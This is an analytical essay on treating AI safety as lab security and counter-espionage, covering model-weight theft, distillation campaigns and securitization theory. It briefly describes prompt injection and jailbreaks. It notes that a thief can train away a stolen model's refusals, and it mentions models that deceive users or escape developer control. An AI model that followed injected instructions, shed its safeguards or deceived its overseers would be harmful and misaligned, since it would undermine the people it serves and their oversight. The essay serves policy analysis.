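# Framing AI Safety as Lab Security and Counter-Espionage: The Risk of Securitization

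## Model weights, espionage and what securitization means

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, from everyday malfunctions to catastrophes such as the loss of human control over very capable machines. The safety community consists of the researchers, institutes, funders and campaigners who worry mainly about catastrophes. Many of them now argue for caution by citing the threat of espionage. A handful of companies (the "labs"), among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models, and rival states, above all China, have reason to steal them. These advocates therefore argue that the labs should guard their work the way a government guards military secrets. They adopt the security frame, which presents AI safety mainly as the protection of AI labs against theft and spying by rival states.

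Critics of the frame can agree that labs need strong security, but they expect the argument to push AI toward state ownership, military control, secrecy and a race between the United States and China, and to make the safety community lose its neutrality. Political scientists call this process securitization and have a theory of how it works. To judge the dispute, a reader needs to know what a thief would gain from an AI model and what the theory claims.

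### Model weights

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers by multiplying and adding, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Those other numbers are the model weights, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next fragment, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After the program has repeated this over an enormous quantity of text, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a finished model in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, as "a large file on a computer".

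Stealing a model's weights pays because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. At that price, a million words cost less than seven dollars. These 2024 figures probably understate how hard it is for a thief to use a stolen model, because a model that fills terabytes of storage needs data-centre hardware to run, which states have and lone hackers usually do not.

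Without a copy of a model's weights, a rival has to repeat the training. For GPT-4, that took the equivalent of thousands of years of work by one specialized chip, plus the training data and the techniques the developer had accumulated. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation. The architecture is hard to keep secret because an engineer can memorize it, many employees have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The weights are easier to protect because the file is so large that a company can watch for a transfer of that size, and few employees need to read all of it. RAND focused on weights because they are valuable and there is a fair chance of defending them, and it graded possible defences on five levels.

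A model's abilities can also spread without anyone stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The new model gains some of the other's abilities without copying its weights, so securing the weights does not prevent distillation. A developer may also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. RAND notes that guarding particular copies then serves no purpose.

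### Why a stolen copy escapes its developer's safeguards

Companies that keep their weights private run the model on their own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and running it themselves also lets them filter questions and answers, find and close suspicious accounts, and alter or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

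Nearly all of these safeguards are outside the weights file. A thief who runs a copy on private machines faces no filter and needs no account, and the company cannot recall the copy. Only the model's trained tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, and the thief can weaken it with a little more training on examples of compliance. RAND therefore judges it very feasible to abuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring."

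Lab security, the protection of AI companies' weights, research and staff against theft, spying and sabotage, is connected to AI safety. *The AI Security Landscape*, by Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and Sella Nevo of RAND, argues that labs must hold off sophisticated attackers both to protect national security and to keep attackers from bypassing safety measures. The first reason depends on there being a rival nation, but bypassed safety measures would be just as bad if a criminal gang were responsible, so a person can argue for strong security on that ground without naming an enemy country.

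Protecting a model's weights from theft, however, does not stop the model from doing harm while it is still in its developer's hands. A lab with perfect security could still release a model that deceives its users or escapes its developer's control. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and illustrates the difference with an example from communications engineering. If noise on the line garbles a message, the recipient can detect the damage with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. An enemy who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so the recipient needs a check that depends on a secret the enemy does not have. The paper warns that using the two terms loosely makes it harder to match the technique to the risk.

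### Three meanings of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" causes further trouble because people use it for quite different work. Harriet Farlow, author of *Practical AI Security* (2026), worked in Australia's cyber and intelligence agency before founding the Australian company Mileva Security Labs. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a post she submitted to the forum LessWrong, she reports what security professionals tell her the phrase means. Some mean securing the AI systems that organizations use, some mean using AI for cyber attack and defence, and some mean protecting the leading labs from espionage or sabotage. Others mention compliance and privacy rules. The post is weak evidence, since an automated filter at LessWrong rejected it, but other published documents use the phrase in each of the three main senses.

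Securing AI systems means stopping outsiders from manipulating them. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them when it reads the text. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes inputs that attackers construct to get the results they want. Farlow and Banfield had already asked the Australian government, in *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, to treat the security of intelligent systems as an extension of cyber security.

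In cyber attack and defence, an AI model is a tool that can find flaws in other people's software for an intruder to exploit or a vendor to repair. Rescorla judges that existing models can mount sophisticated attacks.

Stopping rivals from stealing models is lab security, and RAND's work on weights belongs here.

*Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter from E-International Relations, recommends asking of any security claim whom it protects, from what, and who does the protecting. Securing AI systems protects the people and organizations that use them from anyone who can type a malicious instruction, and the engineers who build the systems do most of the protecting. Cyber defence with AI protects computer networks in general. Lab security protects a company, and in the security frame it protects a nation through that company, from foreign intelligence services. A government is an obvious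 candidate to do that protecting, so the worry about securitization applies more readily to lab security than to the other two.

The meanings of security also compete for attention, and a lab that guards its model weights well may still sell a product that is vulnerable to prompt injection. Farlow fears that once people treat a technology mainly as a national security asset, they will care less about building trustworthy systems and more about staying ahead of adversaries. She sells training in the security of AI systems, so she has a stake in the complaint. But she grants that some of the measures she has in mind, such as export controls on chips, may be justified.

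### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, central figures in the Copenhagen School of international relations, set out the theory in *Security* (1998). At the time, traditionalists wanted to confine security studies to military and political affairs, while wideners wanted to add the economy, society and the environment. Traditionalists objected that so broad a subject would lose its coherence. In response, the book proposes defining security as a particular type of politics, a way of handling an issue that people can apply to many kinds of issue.

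The central idea comes from Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, which treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that itself performs an action, like placing a bet or naming a ship. By calling a development a security problem, a state's representative claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

In securitization theory, a securitizing actor, usually someone with the standing to be heard, claims that something in need of protection (the referent object) faces an existential threat, meaning a danger to its survival. The claim is only a securitizing move until the audience, the people whose acceptance the actor needs, accepts it. Their acceptance legitimizes exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that would not pass in ordinary political bargaining. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the 1998 definition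 of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

The referent object, the thing to be protected, need not be a state. LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* gives a group's identity and an endangered species as examples. For AI, the main division is between national securitization, which aims to protect one nation, and macrosecuritization, which aims to protect something larger than a state, usually humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) argues that the two can operate side by side but often clash, because competition between states can undermine the coordination that a danger to everyone requires. Aschenbrenner's chapter is a clear example of national securitization. Its referent object is America, and the threat is that the Chinese Communist Party will obtain the weights. Based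 on the labs' own beliefs, he calls the coming technology the most powerful weapon America has ever built.

Farlow uses encryption as a precedent from outside AI. In the 1990s, strong encryption began to make private communications unreadable to investigators, even with a warrant. Governments (the securitizing actors) argued that this endangered national security and proposed an exceptional measure, a built-in backdoor through which their agencies could read messages. Criminals and foreign spies could have used the backdoor too. The proposal by itself was a securitizing move, and completing the securitization depended on legislators, companies and the public accepting the measure.

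In securitization theory, a securitized threat can be real. Encryption, for example, did hamper wiretaps. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain that securitizing an issue means someone has persuasively portrayed it as a danger to a state's survival, whether or not it is one. A real danger may also stay outside security politics because no one portrays it persuasively. A person can therefore believe that foreign agents will steal model weights and still worry about securitization, and evidence that theft is likely does not resolve that worry.

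Wæver objected to the assumption that more security is always better, and critics of the security frame have taken up his objection. He argued that the word "security" is historically associated with defence and the state, so treating even environmental damage as a security matter evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which "is not always an improvement". He added that power holders can use the label to gain control over an issue, because the state and its elites ultimately decide what counts as a security problem.

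Later scholars have made this scheme less strict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a distinction between threat-based and risk-based securitization. Threat-based securitization points to direct harm and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. Risk-based securitization points to conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. So an official can speak of AI in security terms without calling for emergency powers.

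### The disputed claim as a chain

In these terms, the critics' argument has four steps. Advocates of lab security claim that foreign theft of AI models threatens the nation. Officials and the public accept the claim. Governments then take exceptional measures, which would otherwise have met resistance. Those measures bring the state control, secrecy and racing that the critics fear. The case against the security frame, at least in this form, depends on all four steps.

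The threat claim is the easiest link to test because it consists of words. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. "Security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". Government texts used both threat-based and risk-based language, depending on the agency, while technical organizations mostly wrote of a danger to humanity. The sample is small and the two researchers chose it themselves, but it suggests that the national version of the claim is one among several. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words cluster together in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was closest to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, and to "health" in the European ones. The Chinese word *anquan*, which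 covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability". The corpus consists of laws, executive orders and strategy papers, where talk of enemies is likely to be rarer than in defence documents.

Acceptance is harder to identify, because the theory requires only that a "relevant" audience be persuaded. For AI that might be a president, a congressional committee, a company's board or the voters, and a critic who doesn't specify the audience can always find someone who was persuaded. If the critic names the audience in advance, acceptance can be tested using votes, polls and the reasons officials give when they act.

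Scholars disagree on what makes a government measure exceptional. The 1998 book requires existential threats, emergency action and breaking free of rules. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* traces a long dispute over whether recourse to extraordinary measures should decide what counts as securitization at all. On the strict reading, an export rule that passes through the normal procedure would not count, however hostile its purpose, while a loose reading would include nearly any AI policy with the word "security" in it.

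The main difficulty with side effects is showing causation, because secrecy or state control may come after the threat claim without being caused by it. Companies hide research from competitors for commercial reasons, and armed forces want capable technology whatever campaigners say. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an August 2026 commentary, sees a steady drift toward controlled information and consolidated power, and attributes it to "innocuous lab decisions and mad executive scrambles" made without malice. He also sketches a security hawk who considers heavy securitization inevitable. If the hawk is right, the security frame changes little, since the same measures would have come without it. It can help to compare cases where governments heard the threat claim and did nothing unusual with cases where they took the same measures without hearing it, and to check the order of events in each.

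Politicians, intelligence agencies and the labs have their own reasons to talk about Chinese spies. To hold the safety community responsible for a measure, a critic would have to show that officials did not already hold the view and took the argument from the community, for instance by pointing to officials who cited its writings or hired its members.

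## What is known about the theft of AI models

The evidence for the threat of theft has to be assessed separately from concerns about the political effects of framing AI safety as a security problem. The strongest version of the claim is that a few companies hold files that may soon matter more to a hostile government than any weapon design. On this view, the companies' defences would probably stop a criminal gang but would probably fail against a determined intelligence service. One successful theft could permanently remove a model from its developer's safeguards and undo years of work.

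### What a state attacker can do

Aschenbrenner, who wants far stricter security than the labs have, calls RAND's 2024 study the best public resource on the subject. RAND's researchers compiled 38 ways to get at model weights and looked for real attacks of each type. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribing staff, having a spy apply for a job, or seizing the site with soldiers. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

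RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The first is amateurs, and the second is professional hackers who go after easy targets. The third includes criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth consists of routine operations by the leading cyber powers, which can run more than 100 of them a year. The fifth consists of top-priority operations by the most capable states, which rarely mount them. The same intelligence agency can therefore belong to the fourth class or the fifth, depending on the priority it gives the target.

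The five security levels match these classes. A company is at level 3, for instance, if it can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a rogue employee. A company reaches level 1 mostly by using modern commercial products properly, and level 2 by applying the industry's best practices everywhere. Level 3 requires the company to let fewer people access the weights, and to make the rest work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. Level 4 requires isolated storage, a ban on electronic devices near it, and hardware that caps how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying them takes more than three weeks, which gives the defenders time to notice.

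Level 5 has to hold against the fifth class of attacker. That might involve the measures Aschenbrenner lists: data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical protection of a military base, research done in rooms built for classified material, security clearances, constant monitoring, limits on leaving the job, and several people's approval before anyone runs any code. He wants the same isolation for the computers that run finished models. It is hard to see how a company could do that and still sell a chatbot over the internet, so security of this kind would change the labs as businesses.

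RAND's ratings of what attackers can do cover only the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Experts estimated that chance, and the researchers used the rough centre of their opinions. The experts disagreed much more about states than about amateurs and criminals. The study is good evidence that a state can defeat ordinary commercial security, but weaker evidence about a state's chances against a lab that has reached level 3.

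The labs may not have reached even level 3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below it. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, made the same assessment under her own name, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She added that the remedies, such as isolating systems and restricting employees' access, could slow model development.

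Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is better evidence than either. In it, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. It also maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level, which would make its own shortfall typical of the industry. Attackers may also be improving. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers people who misused its models, describes adversaries who work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. If so, RAND's 2024 estimates of what each class of attacker can do are probably too low by now.

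### Why a theft would matter for safety

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to do AI research itself. A rival that stole such a model could immediately use it to build a better one, and could catch up from far behind. Terrorists and rogue states could also get a copy without its safeguards, along with any weapons it might devise. American developers would also lose time they need to get safety right. A lead of one or two years would give them a reasonable margin, but with a lead of one or two months they would have to race through the most dangerous period.

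The argument about preserving a lead is the one that should persuade people who care about safety but have no stake in which country wins. It assumes that the leading lab will use its lead to be more cautious, which competition at home makes doubtful. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a post from early 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage judges that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. An American lab with perfectly secure weights would still have other American labs close behind it. Security against China preserves time for safety work only if something else, such as regulation or an agreement among the labs, keeps them from using up that time competing with one another.

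Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would not do much for China. This is less true of newer models. By December 2026, US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread, Daily Sabah reported. A spy agency would want such a system for its current abilities, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

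Leopold Aschenbrenner worries at least as much about the theft of algorithmic secrets, the know-how for building a model, as about the theft of model weights. He thinks having these secrets is worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power, and in 2024 he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and it is unclear from public evidence whether he was right. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model, R1, whose training resembled an approach OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier. Theft could explain the resemblance, but so could distillation, hints in what OpenAI released, or good independent work.

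A year later, Jason Ross Arnold called for military protection in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. He proposes tiered rules. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would face mandatory safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, the government would audit data centres, vet staff and treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length on the harms of government secrecy, thinks a full "Manhattan Project-like program" may not be necessary. He also expects the national security framing to win over defence-minded lawmakers who would otherwise resist regulation.

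His evidence that theft is already happening is weaker than his evidence that it could happen. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI for the claim that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights and architectures, but the findings he relays concern vulnerabilities, such as an attack costing under $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. He also quotes a description of the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", which comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner also quotes, went on, "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated". When several writers repeat an assumption like this, readers can mistake it for several separate reports.

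Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that labs cannot keep out a sophisticated state, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He agrees that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, and that security slows research. No company could accept a measure that halved its pace of research, or one that annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Requiring clearances of everyone would also exclude the many non-citizens whom American labs depend on. He still thinks that companies can protect the weights. Like RAND, he bases this on the size of the file and the small number of people who need direct access to it. He concludes that a company can build a data centre that lets ordinary traffic through and blocks anything that looks like the file. Banks and internet companies already guard cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars on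 the same principle. His main technical reservation is that confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, did not yet work at the size of real models.

Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether labs can protect know-how. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, so a lab can vet and monitor them. Brundage thinks most of these secrets are too burdensome to protect, because a researcher can carry one out in memory and pass it on in a sentence or two. He also worries less about losing them, since a secret is only useful to someone with enough computing hardware, which governments can control to some extent. Much of the dispute about securitization depends on who is right, because clearances, compartments and surveillance of staff mainly protect what people know. A lab that focused on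 protecting the model file would still have to watch the few employees with access to it, but could do most of the rest with engineering.

### Insiders and intruders

In the best-documented theft of AI technology, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in 2022. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government directed him. The secrets concerned the chips, and the software for managing them, in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. None of the charges concerned a model's weights.

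The Ding case is strong evidence of the threat from insiders. Ding took the files from a company that, in Aschenbrenner's view, perhaps had the best security of any AI lab, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk. The case is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because a file of several terabytes does not fit into a personal account as easily as a few thousand pages of documents. It also supports taking Aschenbrenner's worry about know-how seriously, since Ding took know-how. In April 2026 Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine technology companies to ask how they manage insider threats and whether they could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

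Outsiders have broken into AI companies too. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. RAND cites older break-ins at Google and Microsoft. Hackers gained the ability to alter Google's source code in a breach made public in 2010, and a group stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. These cases show that capable companies lose valuable files to outsiders, but none of them involved a state stealing model weights, which is the event people fear.

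### Distillation

Most of the recent official accusations, and nearly all of the numbers, concern distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The same month OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. The Next Web attributes over 13 million of the Claude exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, about one percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

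The government made the same accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, wrote to federal agencies about the copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that his memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes Kratsios as saying that the distillers used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

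On 8 September the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory on the campaigns. MeriTalk reported that the agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each firm had targeted and how it disguised its requests. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

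The evidence that the campaigns took place is about as strong as any in this field. The developers hold the logs and have published counts of the accounts and exchanges involved, and three agencies endorsed the finding. However, the agencies probably worked partly from the companies' data, so their advisory is not a fully independent check. The companies also have a commercial interest in restraining cheaper rivals. Computer Weekly notes that the same American firms have themselves been accused of training on data without permission.

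How much the Chinese companies gained is far less certain. CyberScoop reported that the agencies inferred from the scale of the activity that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. In a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen went further, finding that "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, or roughly 2.5 trillion tokens at about four bytes each. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than half a percent of that. By this rough calculation, distillation cannot have replaced most of the training, but a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a great deal about reasoning or writing code once most of the training is done. Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities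 of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

That article also shows how the categories get confused. Its headline calls the activity espionage, and its text describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, but the passage of Kratsios's memo that ASIS International quotes concerns customers with false identities who sent the models prompts. The difference matters for policy. Distillation circumvents the defences that companies have built around their weights, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes (CNAS, 2026). An isolated data centre with armed guards would not have stopped any of the 16 million exchanges, though stricter checks on customers and limits on queries might have stopped some. Brundage doubts that companies can do much of this without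 making their products less useful.

Distillation does support the security frame in other ways. It is good evidence of motive, since companies that create thousands of false accounts to copy a model would presumably want its weights too. Kratsios also said that distillation lets copiers remove safeguards, a milder form of the harm that people worried about safety expect from stolen weights.

### Stolen weights

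Very few thefts of frontier model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted it online. In early 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak has a known link to a foreign intelligence service, and both companies have voluntarily published the weights of other models.

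Few cases are known in which malicious actors stole model weights, in contrast to the many reports of distillation, according to Alexandra Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (French translation). Her report covers a request made at the end of September 2026 by Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the ranking Democrat on the House Select Committee on China. He asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Alper. Committee members had examined China's efforts to acquire American AI at a hearing in April, summarized in *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (House Select Committee on the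 CCP Democrats, 2026).

Khanna's letters contain both of the securitizing claims that the theory separates, one with humanity as the referent object and the other with the nation. In a single sentence, he wrote that all of humanity could be in danger if a hostile non-state group stole an advanced model's weights, and that America could lose its lead at a click if China stole them.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence of how many thefts have taken place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. But secrecy is not evidence of theft, so anyone who claims China already has the weights needs some positive sign of it. The House chairmen attached a classified annex to their November report, so officials may know of cases that outsiders cannot check.

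The distillation campaigns suggest, however, that the six Chinese firms behind them did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company that had the weights of Claude or GPT could run the model itself as often as it liked, and would have little reason to risk exposure by continuing to buy answers through false accounts. This inference applies only to those firms and does not rule out a theft after the campaigns. An intelligence service might also keep a stolen model for its own use, particularly one that is good at hacking or codebreaking.

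The absence of known cases is also less reassuring about future models than about past ones. Until recently a state could get much of what it wanted from published research, open-weight models and distillation, so it may not have bothered with the harder task of stealing a model. Better answers to Khanna would help, but even complete answers would give only a minimum number of thefts, because according to RAND most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

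## How a claim of threat turns into exceptional measures

Critics of the security frame can accept the evidence about theft and distillation and still worry about what a state does once its leaders believe that the nation's survival depends on AI. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, considers whether to treat climate change as a security matter and notes that people associate securitization with stronger executive power, suspended rights, secrecy and state violence. That association does not show that claims of threat cause these measures. To show that, a researcher needs cases in which such a claim succeeded and cases in which it failed. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears collected ten cases, all involving dangers to humanity as a whole.

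### Sears's ten threats to humanity

Sears asked why states so often fail to act against dangers that could end civilization. He defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), though later writers date it to 2023. He died in a fire in March 2023, before he could turn the thesis into a book.

Five of Sears's ten cases concern weapons: the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause) and biological weapons. Four are environmental: the ozone hole, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency" and biodiversity loss. The tenth is AI. In each case, people with some authority had described a threat to all of humanity and asked for extraordinary action, and Sears wanted to know whether the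 great powers came to agree with them. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew him, writes that the great powers agreed about proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not about the control of atomic energy, climate change, nuclear prohibition, AI or biodiversity loss. They also agreed about the ozone hole, which makes four out of ten.

The abstract of Sears's thesis, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, argues that the great powers decide between them whether a claim of macrosecuritization succeeds, because no world government can speak or act for humanity. Their leaders choose between two accounts of the danger. In what Sears calls humanity securitization, the danger is the technology itself, and the remedy is joint restraint. In national securitization, the danger is a rival state, and the remedy is to be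 stronger than that rival. Sears concluded that action fails when leaders accept the national account and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

In his account, which story prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence with the government, and what political leaders believe about threats. He traced these factors through three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

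The atomic case shows that a claim of threat to humanity can fail to persuade governments. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would not give up their bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not forgo its own while the Americans kept theirs. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control, but by then they had less influence with the government. Their case only partly persuaded President Truman, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 article that builds on Sears.

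Biological weapons are the only one of the three detailed cases counted as a success, and Belfield doubts whether they should be. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then cheated, running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty succeeded in getting the great powers to agree, but if success means reducing the danger, it looks more like a failure, which would leave no success among the three cases. Belfield also suggests another example of great-power cooperation, the limits that the superpowers accepted on anti-ballistic missiles.

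How much states had to give up may explain the pattern as well as the two stories do. By 1972 both superpowers could deter each other with nuclear weapons and lost little by renouncing biological weapons. Non-proliferation let the nuclear powers keep their own arsenals, and chemical companies found substitutes for the gases that damage the ozone layer. Giving up nuclear weapons or fossil fuels would have been a much larger sacrifice. Leaders may therefore talk about rivals when restraint would require a large sacrifice, in which case their reluctance produces the national story rather than the reverse. Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since three concern nuclear arms control and two concern the climate. AI is commercially and militarily valuable, so both explanations imply that attempts at restraint will fail.

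Other scholars explain some of the same failures differently. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov examine the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent conditions. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the article behind the summary mentioned above, emphasizes timing. When the bomb was invented, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had organized their defence around nuclear weapons and would have found it hard to stop relying on them. The article suggests that AI could follow the same course, because each step may look worth the risk to whoever takes it.

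A claim made on behalf of humanity is not automatically safer than one made on behalf of a nation. When Sears presented his earlier idea of "existential security" to Belfield's institute in 2020, it set off a debate about whether securitizing such risks could also justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. Hobson and Corry (2023) reply to the same idea in *Existential security*, asking in the subtitle whether it means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Sears came to share some of this unease and wondered "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

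### The case against Aschenbrenner

In 2024 critics within the safety community used Sears's theory to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times, "humanity" six times, and "existential" seven times. Three of the uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one unambiguously refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. By Sears's criteria, this kind of story makes cooperation fail.

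The critics' more original argument is that Aschenbrenner is campaigning for a state AI project while presenting it as a forecast. He expects the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI in what he calls "the Project", whether anyone likes it or not. By his own estimates, building AGI will be enormously expensive, and if it costs ten or a hundred times more than he thinks, only a state could pay for it. A state would pay only if its leaders believed that AGI was a matter of survival, and the purpose of the essay is to convince them. If he had not persuaded anyone, AGI might take longer to arrive, and a pause would require less of governments, because they would only have to forgo spending they had not yet decided on.

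The critics also doubt that a government would use its lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. To do so, it would have to reverse the securitization that produced the lead. Leaders who have accepted that survival depends on winning find it hard to slow down, and they can keep believing they are in a race after it has ended. The Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, continued after the Allies learned that Germany did not have one. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist.

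These examples are suggestive, but the critics picked them because they fit. The superpowers also negotiated limits on missiles while each regarded the other as a mortal threat, so national securitization does not always prevent restraint. The critics object to the argument that the nation must win, but they think governments can restrict the spread of model weights and require better cybersecurity through ordinary politics, without declaring an emergency.

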